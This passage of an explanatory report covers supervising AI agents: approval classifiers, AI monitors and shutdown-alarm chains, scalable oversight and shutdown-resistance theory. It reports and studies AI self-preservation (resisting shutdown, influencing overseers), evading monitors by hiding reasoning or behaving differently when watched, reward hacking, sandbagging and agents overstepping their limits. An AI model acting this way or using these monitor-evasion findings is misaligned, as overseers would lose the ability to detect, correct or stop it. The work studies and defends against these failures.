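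These numbers favor the classifier, but they leave out the 9,990 safe actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-alarm rates for a version from earlier in 2026. The classifier first runs a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

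| Who decides | Dangerous actions missed, of 10 | Safe actions blocked, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| People, at the testers' average | 8.6 | About 300, if they refuse 3 percent of prompts |
| Classifier, August experiment | 1.1 | Not published |
| Earlier classifier, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| Earlier classifier, fast filter only | 0.7 | 849 |

The figure of 300 comes from the 97 percent approval rate. Not all refusals are errors, since some correct a poor approach, but manual approval still interrupts a lot of safe work.

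How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. In auto mode, 40 false alarms a day are a minor nuisance. The agent receives the refusal and tries another way, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. The program returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The choice changes if a person has to review every block. At one minute each, the two-stage classifier creates about 48 minutes of review a day, and roughly one in six blocks involves a dangerous action. The fast filter creates more than 14 hours of review a day, and only about one in 92 blocks involves a dangerous action. In theory the fast filter misses the fewest dangerous actions, but its reviewers would soon approve actions by habit again. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that because reviewers tire, referring too many actions to them can reduce safety,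 and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding them with requests.

Letting people overrule the classifier also lets more dangerous actions through. The two-stage version would catch 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions. If reviewers then approved 46 percent of those, as Yan's participants did with overreach, another 3.8 would go through, raising the total missed from 1.7 to 5.5. For the worst cases, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic designed the classifier never to give approval. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking to approve.

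None of this shows that a classifier is safer than a careful person. Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably be less safe after switching to the earlier version. But careful review is practical only if people see far fewer requests. At one minute per prompt, reviewing 10,000 prompts takes about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people.

### Approving plans instead of steps

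An agent can make fewer approval requests by presenting a plan before it starts. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts, so they evidently read plans. A plan describes a purpose in ordinary language and arrives before the user is absorbed in the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a typical permission prompt as a raw command on a single line. But a rejection rate does not measure how many dangers people catch, because users may reject a safe plan when they want a different design.

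*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 48-participant experiment comparing four ways of supervising agents that operate websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that relied on plans, but participants using those strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they appeared.

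This is to be expected, because a plan omits the details. "Delete the old test data" may be a sensible step even if the command names the wrong folder. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch such an error. The agent also may not stay within the limits that a user has in mind. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

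Plan approval is therefore worth having, but it needs two additions. The program should enforce the plan's limits, for example by giving the agent access only to the folders that the plan mentions. The agent should also need separate approval for steps that nobody can undo. Such steps may be rare. In Anthropic's February study, an AI model estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions taken by customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a person would need to approve about 80 of every 10,000 actions, which would take one employee less than an hour and a half. Most of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed (65 percent) also wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

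## Supervising work that people cannot check unaided

Even if people approve every irreversible step, someone still has to check what an agent did the rest of the time, and the records can be far too long to read. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set later found to contain another incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading those 9.2 million at one minute each would take a person about 80 years of full-time work.

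Agents can also work too fast for people to follow, or produce work, such as a long mathematical proof, that readers cannot judge however much time they have. AI monitors help mainly with volume and speed. For work too advanced for people to judge, researchers have proposed splitting it into parts, having models debate it, and checking it as a formal proof.

### AI monitors

A monitor is an automated system that checks another system's actions and raises alarms. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The monitor receives a record of the watched agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

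The approval classifier in Claude Code checks each action before it runs. A monitor can check a longer sequence of actions, which matters when each one looks harmless on its own. If an invoice-paying agent opens a supplier's record, changes the bank account and pays a bill, each action is routine, but the sequence might be fraud. OpenAI has built a monitor for long tasks that checks the whole sequence and can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

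Checking everything with a large model would take a lot of computing power, so companies filter in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The first consists of probes, small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Suspicious cases go to AI reviewers and investigators, which use more computing power. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that these later stages examine actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behavior or unauthorized access. Even with this filtering, monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

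A monitor can be less capable than the agent it watches. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well monitors can detect misbehavior, found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent improves when it gets more computing time, and improves faster if it can read the agent's reasoning. Monitors that read reasoning also did better than those that saw only actions. A company could therefore use an older model it knows well to watch a newer one.

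Many monitors work after the fact, so they prevent harm only if an alarm leads to a stop in time.

### An alarm chain with a deadline

OpenAI tightened its procedure for alarms after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The chain for the most severe alerts now has these time limits:

| Step | Who or what acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert | Automated monitors | 30 minutes after the activity reaches the monitoring system (a target) |
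| Judge the alert | Safety, security and research staff | 30 minutes after the page |
| Stop the model's output | A central stopping system | 35 seconds after the decision |

Under the second limit, which is the important one, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They therefore do not need to prove that something is wrong before they interrupt an expensive training run, which removes one of the incentives that keep overseers from using their authority.

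The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a system that tracks and stops models across the company's research computers. OpenAI built the system to stop the models' output even if Control Room itself fails. The whole chain can still take just over an hour, which is fast enough for an intrusion that develops over days but far too long if an agent is about to delete a database. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat favorable because OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using hindsight from the same incident.

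Coverage matters as much as speed. OpenAI had monitors in July, but it was not running them on the evaluations where the break-in started. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its stronger Astra models, the rule also covers all other tool use.

OpenAI's stated goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, with milder responses to lesser ones. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company repeated this plan in a September letter to two members of Congress, but that the process depends on people for now. Automation would save up to 30 minutes per alarm, but every severe false alarm would cause an interruption. That is reasonable during a test, which the company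 can restart, but would be much harder to accept in a hospital or a power grid.

### What monitors catch and miss

Anthropic has published detection rates for simulated misbehavior in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and tested its monitoring ten times on each. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in some trials, and 20 in none.

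Anthropic reports that the monitoring caught 50 percent of the attacks overall. That figure seems to count an attack as caught if the monitoring flagged it at least once in ten trials, but in ordinary use a monitor may get only one chance. If the monitoring caught each of the 12 intermediate attacks between one and nine times, it caught between 23 and 47 percent of the attacks in an average trial.

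AI reviewers can do much better when the misbehavior is easier to recognize. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarizes a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. GPT-5 caught about 98 percent of these cases, though it missed subtle ones. Detection rates for sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance, were 71 to 81 percent, and all the sandbagging cases were artificial.

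The reviewers in that study also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three in five alarms were false. If misbehavior were ten times as rare and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, 2,000 real catches would come with about 30,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 16 would be real. The staff who answer those alarms would face the same fatigue as users who approve prompts all day. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, therefore treats a flag as a reason to review an agent's actions, not as proof that it disobeyed.

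Outside testers have also found gaps in companies' monitoring.

### Why systems are becoming harder to monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended reading models' reasoning as a safety measure, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. UK AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without any written working, which leaves nothing to check for a monitor that relies on written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student 40 minutes, while no previously tested model had got beyond problems of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

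Models have also gained more control over what they write in their reasoning. When researchers told them to leave certain content out, recent models did so better than earlier ones, though they still struggled once the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This shows what models can do when instructed, but UK AISI gave no figures for how often they leave content out in normal use.

Finally, some models behave differently when they appear to be under observation. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. In 96 percent of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Such suspicion matters only if the model acts on it, because its good behavior in the test is then weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

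There is some evidence that models act on the awareness that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57 to 53 percent). The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. Anthropic looked for the same effect in the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, and in 43 percent of audit transcripts an automated judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this does not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. The objection is fair, because people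 who rely on the audit need to know how far to discount its results.

The decline seems to be partly a side effect of progress in AI. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. The paper predicts that monitoring models by reading their reasoning will become harder as they grow more capable.

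Developers can also make the problem worse by training on a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety card on a small training run that did this. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI says the company designs its training to minimize this risk.

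Even honest-looking reasoning can mislead a monitor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that attacked real people during a security test. In its reasoning, the model often claimed that the targets were simulated and gave invalid arguments for this. A monitor that accepted those arguments would have seen no reason for alarm.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Anyone who relies on a monitor should therefore remeasure its detection rate whenever the underlying model changes.

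### Work that is too advanced to judge

A monitor may show that an agent stayed within its permissions without showing that its work is correct. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people judge the work of systems that know more than they do.

One approach is to break a task into parts that people can check. OpenAI tried this in 2021 with summaries of whole books. A model summarized short passages, then combined those summaries in stages until one remained. A person could check any step against the text it summarized without reading the book. This method is most likely to miss errors in how the parts fit together, so someone has to check that as well. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. An inspector who looked at either piece alone could have found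 the arithmetic correct.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models defend opposite answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Each debater attacks the other's argument, which should narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, such as one line of a calculation. The method relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges had to answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help.

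It is less certain whether debate still works when the gap in ability is large. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different strengths in four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. One game was a debate, and in another the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. The researchers measured how success in each game depended on general ability. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 Elo points above the initial overseer, with intermediate models checking one another in a chain. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

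Oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0 percent in the backdoor game and 9.4 percent in a war game. The rates were lower against stronger opponents. These figures are extrapolations from short games with a clear winner, so they do not predict failure rates in a real company. They suggest that debate is more robust than the alternatives tested, but not robust enough to be the only safeguard against a much more capable system.

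Formal proof checking can avoid the problem of a weak judge. A person writes the claim in a precise language such as Lean, and the model writes a proof in the same language. A small, well-tested program then checks that every step follows from the rules. An invalid step fails the check, however clever or untrustworthy the author of the proof is. People only have to confirm that the formal claim matches what they meant, which is usually much easier than following the proof.

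The same method works for software if someone can state exactly what the program should do. A company could prove that its payment program never pays the same invoice number twice, but not that the supplier delivered the goods, because that depends on facts outside the program. Most of what agents do, such as answering customers or choosing a supplier, has no exact definition of success, so people still need the less certain methods to check it.

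### Whether a system watched only by another AI is supervised

Suppose that an AI monitor watches an agent and can stop it, and that no person looks at either in normal operation. One view is that the agent is unsupervised, because supervision means that *people* can know what a system does and can change or end it. On this view, the monitor is another part of the machine. It may share the agent's faults, and adding a second monitor to watch the first raises the same question about the second.

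The other answer is that people have long used tools to supervise. Nobody at a bank reads every payment, and a filter that blocks suspicious ones counts as control even while the staff are asleep. Someone chose the filter's rules, tests it and is responsible for its mistakes. If people do the same for an AI that monitors an agent, they are supervising the agent through that monitor.

The second answer is right in principle, but it depends on conditions that a company has to demonstrate. The first is that the monitor's errors are sufficiently independent of the agent's, and of any other monitor's. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions would together miss 1 percent if their errors were independent, but still 10 percent if they missed the same ones. In Anthropic's test of 40 simulated attacks, independent trials would have left only about three undetected after ten attempts,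 even at the lowest average detection rate consistent with the results (23 percent), but the monitoring missed 20. It evidently had blind spots that running it again did not remove. A different model, or a check that does not use a language model, is more likely to help.

People can also miss the same dangers that a monitor misses. In Anthropic's approval experiment, the testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

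People also need access to the evidence itself, because they cannot check a monitor's account without it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that when the research group METR investigated the July break-in, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze them. The investigators worried about whether the AI was telling them the truth, but they could check its claims against the original transcripts.

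Reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitor cleared can show whether it is missing common faults. If people read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the cleared transcripts contain a problem. But Anthropic's first scan left roughly 472 million transcripts unflagged, and 1 percent of those would be 4.7 million. To test whether a monitor catches rare and serious faults, a company has to plant examples and count how many the monitor finds.

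The last condition is that an alarm leads to action. If a monitor can only write to a log, someone with the authority to stop the agent must read the log in time to do so. If the monitor can stop the agent by itself, people must be able to review the decision, correct the monitor and decide whether the agent may restart. OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown could therefore count as supervised without a person approving each stop, if staff can see why it stopped the agent and change how it acts next time.

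## Why an agent might resist being switched off, and designs meant to prevent it

Even if a monitor raises an alarm in time, people may fail to stop an agent that works against them. An agent that exchanges messages with staff, for example, could talk them out of shutting it down. Researchers worked out why an agent might resist shutdown long before any agent was able to. They treated the agent as a decision-maker that picks the action with the best expected result. In this theory, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses it, which doesn't imply that it has feelings or fears death.

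### Staying on as a means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system built to pursue almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it can do little to achieve that goal once it is off. One of his examples was a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a shorter version of the argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

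Even simple agents can learn to avoid dying without being given survival as a goal. Conitzer cites an experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues in which curiosity-driven agents played games and were rewarded only for reaching something unfamiliar. The agents learned to avoid dying, although death only sent them back to the beginning of the game, because the beginning had become familiar and returning there earned them little.

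The argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions for their effect on a goal, recognizes that someone may switch it off, and has some way to prevent this. It also assumes that staying on helps achieve the goal, which it does not if the work is finished or a replacement would do it better. Finally, it assumes that nothing else the agent values outweighs what it gains by staying on. How well the first assumption fits language models is debatable, but *ShutdownMod* reports that some continued after a stop request and gave the unfinished task as their reason.

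Later work tried to turn the claim about "almost any goal" into a theorem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The agent has further choices only if it enters a room. Suppose, to simplify, that the rooms contain three places where the agent could end up, so that there are four possible outcomes including shutdown. If the agent's goal is equally likely to rank these four outcomes in any order, there is only a one in four chance that it ranks shutdown first.

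Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this reasoning to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They start with any goal for which shutting down is the best choice in some new situation, then swap the value of being off with the value of another state that the agent can keep returning to. Under the resulting goal, shutting down is no longer best for an agent that cares enough about the distant future. If the situation never came up in training, both goals fit the training equally well. With nine states available for the swap, at most one in ten of the possible goals favors shutdown.

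In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counting goals does not tell us how likely each one is. Training also shapes behavior in situations it did not include. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He also questions the last assumption in Omohundro's argument, since an agent might care about people's wishes as well as its task. Both objections are sound, so the argument cannot establish that a particular agent will resist. It still gives developers a good reason to train for compliance deliberately, because training an agent to succeed at its task gives it only a reason to keep running. Thorstad accepts that practice with shutdown requests during training could improve safety.

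### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell described conditions under which an agent would choose to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, the agent's only goal is to do what a person wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the agent off.

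Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The agent therefore does best by letting the person switch it off.

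Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is at least as good as acting, which is worth 2, only if *e* is at most 0.4. If the agent is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.05.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest human error rate at which the agent defers |
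|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the agent defers only if the person is wrong no more often than the agent expects to be. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the person must be for it to defer. Delay also matters more as confidence grows. At 99 percent confidence, deferring to a person who is never wrong raises the agent's expected payoff by only 0.1, so the agent will not ask if waiting for an answer would lower its payoff by more than that.

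Real overseers may not be accurate enough for an agent to keep deferring to them. In Anthropic's approval experiment, people allowed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands, and users in general refuse about 3 percent of approval prompts. If an agent in this game expected its overseer to respond at these rates, it would stop deferring once it was more than about 82 percent sure that its action was right.

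That would be reasonable if the agent's confidence were justified. But suppose it is 95 percent sure its actions are good when only 60 percent are, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The agent estimates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 5, so the agent bypasses the person when it needs correction.

An agent has more reason to defer to people when its action could do great harm. If a bad outcome has a value of −1,000 instead of −10, acting alone is worse than switching off unless the agent is more than 99 percent sure the outcome will be good. This helps only if the agent recognizes how much harm the action could do.

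Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyze a version of the shutdown problem in which the agent learns what a person wants from the person's choices. They prove that the agent has a reason to defer to a fallible person only if it represents its own uncertainty. They also criticize developers for usually making annotators pick one of two answers even when they cannot rank them. Annotators may then choose differently the next time, which the agent interprets as human error, and this weakens its reason to defer. They propose letting people say that two options are not comparable.

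### Compensating the agent for shutdown

The off-switch game depends on an agent whose goal is to do what people want. Other designs are meant to work even if training has given the agent the wrong goal.

Thorstad lists four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for calling an agent "corrigible". The agent must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve their ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues examined an approach called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong also developed. Designers add a correction to the agent's goal so that being shut down is always worth as much to it as continuing. If the agent expects 100 points from continuing and none from being shut down, the correction gives it 100 points for being shut down, so it gains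 nothing by resisting.

The correction has to equal the agent's own estimate of what continuing is worth. If that estimate is 100 points, a correction of 95 gives the agent a reason to prevent the shutdown, and a correction of 105 gives it a reason to cause one. Because the estimate changes as the agent learns, the designers have to make the correction change with it.

Even an exact correction meets only part of the definition. An indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken off switch or to make sure that people can stop the programs it creates. If it can finish its work slightly faster by rerouting a cable that happens to connect the switch, it will do so.

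### Learning from interruptions

An agent may also learn by trial and error to avoid interruptions, without reasoning about shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for an outdoor trip and 6 for an indoor one, and staff stop half of the outdoor trips at the door because of traffic. If the robot averages its results, outdoor trips appear to be worth 5 points. It therefore learns to stay inside, where staff don't stop it, even though they meant only to stop individual trips.

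In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed training agents with methods that do not have this effect. One is Q-learning, a standard method that values a position by the best action available there, whatever the agent did next. If the robot reaches the door and someone overrides "continue" with "stop", the poor result lowers the estimated value of stopping, but reaching the door is still worth 10 because continuing would have earned 10. A related method called SARSA learns from the action that actually followed, so it produces the 5-point estimate unless designers modify it.

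This solves a problem in training, but it does not cover an agent that can work out, without any earlier interruptions, that being shut down would prevent it from finishing its task. Developers also commonly train language models with methods that, like SARSA, learn from what actually happened.

### Why usefulness and indifference to the button conflict

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the difficulty more precise in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He asks that an agent with a shutdown button shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

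Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press an agent's off button. The agent can leave the chance as it is, lower it to 10 percent, or raise it to 90 percent. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 0, leaving the chance alone has an expected value of 5, lowering it 9, and raising it 1, so the agent would try to prevent the press. If being off were worth 12, the expected values would be 11, 10.2 and 11.8, and the agent would try to get someone to press the button. The agent has a reason to interfere unless the two outcomes are worth exactly the same to it.

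Thornley's first theorem proves this for agents that satisfy six conditions, most of them standard assumptions about rational choice. His second, as Benavoli and colleagues summarize it, adds that an agent that distinguishes outcomes finely enough to be useful will often prefer that the button be pressed or that it stay unpressed. *The Shutdown Problem* also shows that more patient agents, which developers want for long projects, will give up more to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day for as long as it runs. If it values each day at 90 percent of the day before, its future is worth 9 points today, and it will give up at most that much to avoid certain shutdown. At 99 percent, it will give up as much as 99 points.

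Thorstad disputes the condition that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds, but drops them when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general, but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. The request also gives the agent information, since people who urgently ask for a shutdown have probably noticed a danger.

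This describes a well-trained agent well. But the second point repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, and an agent confident in its own judgment will learn little from a request to shut down. The first point requires the agent to care about people's wishes, and a shutdown design is most needed when training has failed to make it care. Thorstad replies that an agent can be less than perfectly obedient and still care enough about people to heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. He may be right about catastrophes, but many ordinary shutdowns concern a budget or a suspected bug, where the agent has less reason to think that continuing would be terrible.

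### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorems that predict resistance to shutdown all assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping this assumption. Thornley's agents would have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he abbreviates as POST.

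Suppose people might shut down an invoice-paying agent at noon or at five. Among days that end at noon, the agent prefers paying 40 invoices correctly to paying 30. But it has no preference between a day that ends at noon and one that ends at five, however many invoices it pays in each, and it chooses between them at random. This is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued the 30-invoice noon day and the 40-invoice noon day the same as one five o'clock day, it would have to value them the same as each other, and it would no longer prefer paying 40.

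Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything to change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown. Suppose a day ending at noon is worth 4 points, a day ending at five is worth 10, and each is equally likely. The agent can give up 1 point to raise the chance of running until five to 90 percent. An ordinary agent does so, because its expected score rises from 7 to 8.4. Thornley's agent compares only days of equal length. Giving up the point would leave it with 3 instead of 4 if it stops at noon and 9 instead of 10 if it stops at five, so it declines.

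#### Training results

Most designs for shutdownable agents remain untested because they are hard to implement with machine learning. An exception is POST, which Thornley et al. first tested in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues then extended the method to neural networks and language models.

In the grid experiments, an agent has a fixed number of moves but can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid repeatedly, and each coin earns

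reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ is below 1, so the reward shrinks when the agent repeats a length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third round, choosing the long run multiplies the agent's reward by 0.9, and choosing the short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent cannot see its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between the two lengths. Its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

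On grids they had not seen, conventionally trained agents always chose the same length. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 to 0.77 on a neutrality scale where 1 is an even split between two lengths. They also collected about 74 percent of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 percent for conventional agents. Their random choices may have kept them from memorizing the training grids.

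A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applied the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers then gave the models 500 multiple-choice problems of a kind not used in training. Each problem included an option that raised the chance that shutdown would come later but gave a worse result for every possible run length.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
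|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Problems where paying was the most likely choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both models ended well below 50 percent, so the training did more than make their choices random. The training was less precise for Llama, which became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so had no downside or was beneficial. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer in order to run longer. The training reduced the rate at which it did so from 91 to 47 percent, which is still far too high for a safety measure.

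These results are encouraging because the models learned a general tendency from simple examples. But they come from small models choosing among written options, not from capable agents with real means of resisting. *The Law of Stop* reviews the engineering literature as a whole and similarly finds real progress on preventing resistance but no robust solution.

#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main criticism is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs gives up valuable work. If a short run collects a coin worth 2 and a longer run collects one worth 4, this neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 4. If the second coin is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The usefulness score in the experiments does not reflect this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

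Thornley argues that these agents can still be useful, because they behave as if they could not affect when they shut down and do their best until then. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test this. The agents should lose little usefulness when staff decide how long they run, as with an invoice system that works until someone closes it for the night. The loss would be larger for an agent that needs to get more time or computing power to finish a job.

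In a discussion of the results, a defender of the proposal also conceded that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create sub-agents, which are programs it starts itself. Exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and the agent would have no reason to hide them merely to keep running. They should therefore be easier to notice, though people would still have to look for them and stop them.

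### Giving the stop command strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues show that no fixed bonus for obeying a stop command is enough to ensure that an agent always obeys. If obeying earns 100 points and each completed task earns 10, the agent obeys when disobeying would let it finish five tasks, but not when it could finish eleven. An infinite bonus also fails, because every obedient action would be worth infinitely much and the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

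One proposal is for the agent to compare its options first by whether they comply with the current command, and to consider the value of the task only among options that comply equally. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under this ranking, no number of unfinished tasks can outweigh a stop command. When there is no such command, the agent can still tell better work from worse.

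The paper does not recommend leaving the agent to learn this ranking from examples of what people choose. If the examples do not record whether someone had asked for a shutdown, the agent learns only whether people want it on or off most of the time. Designers would have to build in the ranking and let the agent learn the rest, and how to do that is an open question. Current language models have no separate component that ranks options this way.

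The proposal also doesn't account for what an agent might do before anyone issues a stop command. An agent that would obey any such command may still benefit from preventing one, for instance by disabling the button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by ranking continued access to the switch as a separate value above the task, but its exact guarantee covers only a single step. It also proves that an agent's obedience is independent of its benefit to people. For example, an invoice agent that obeys every stop command can still pay the wrong suppliers all night if nobody issues one.

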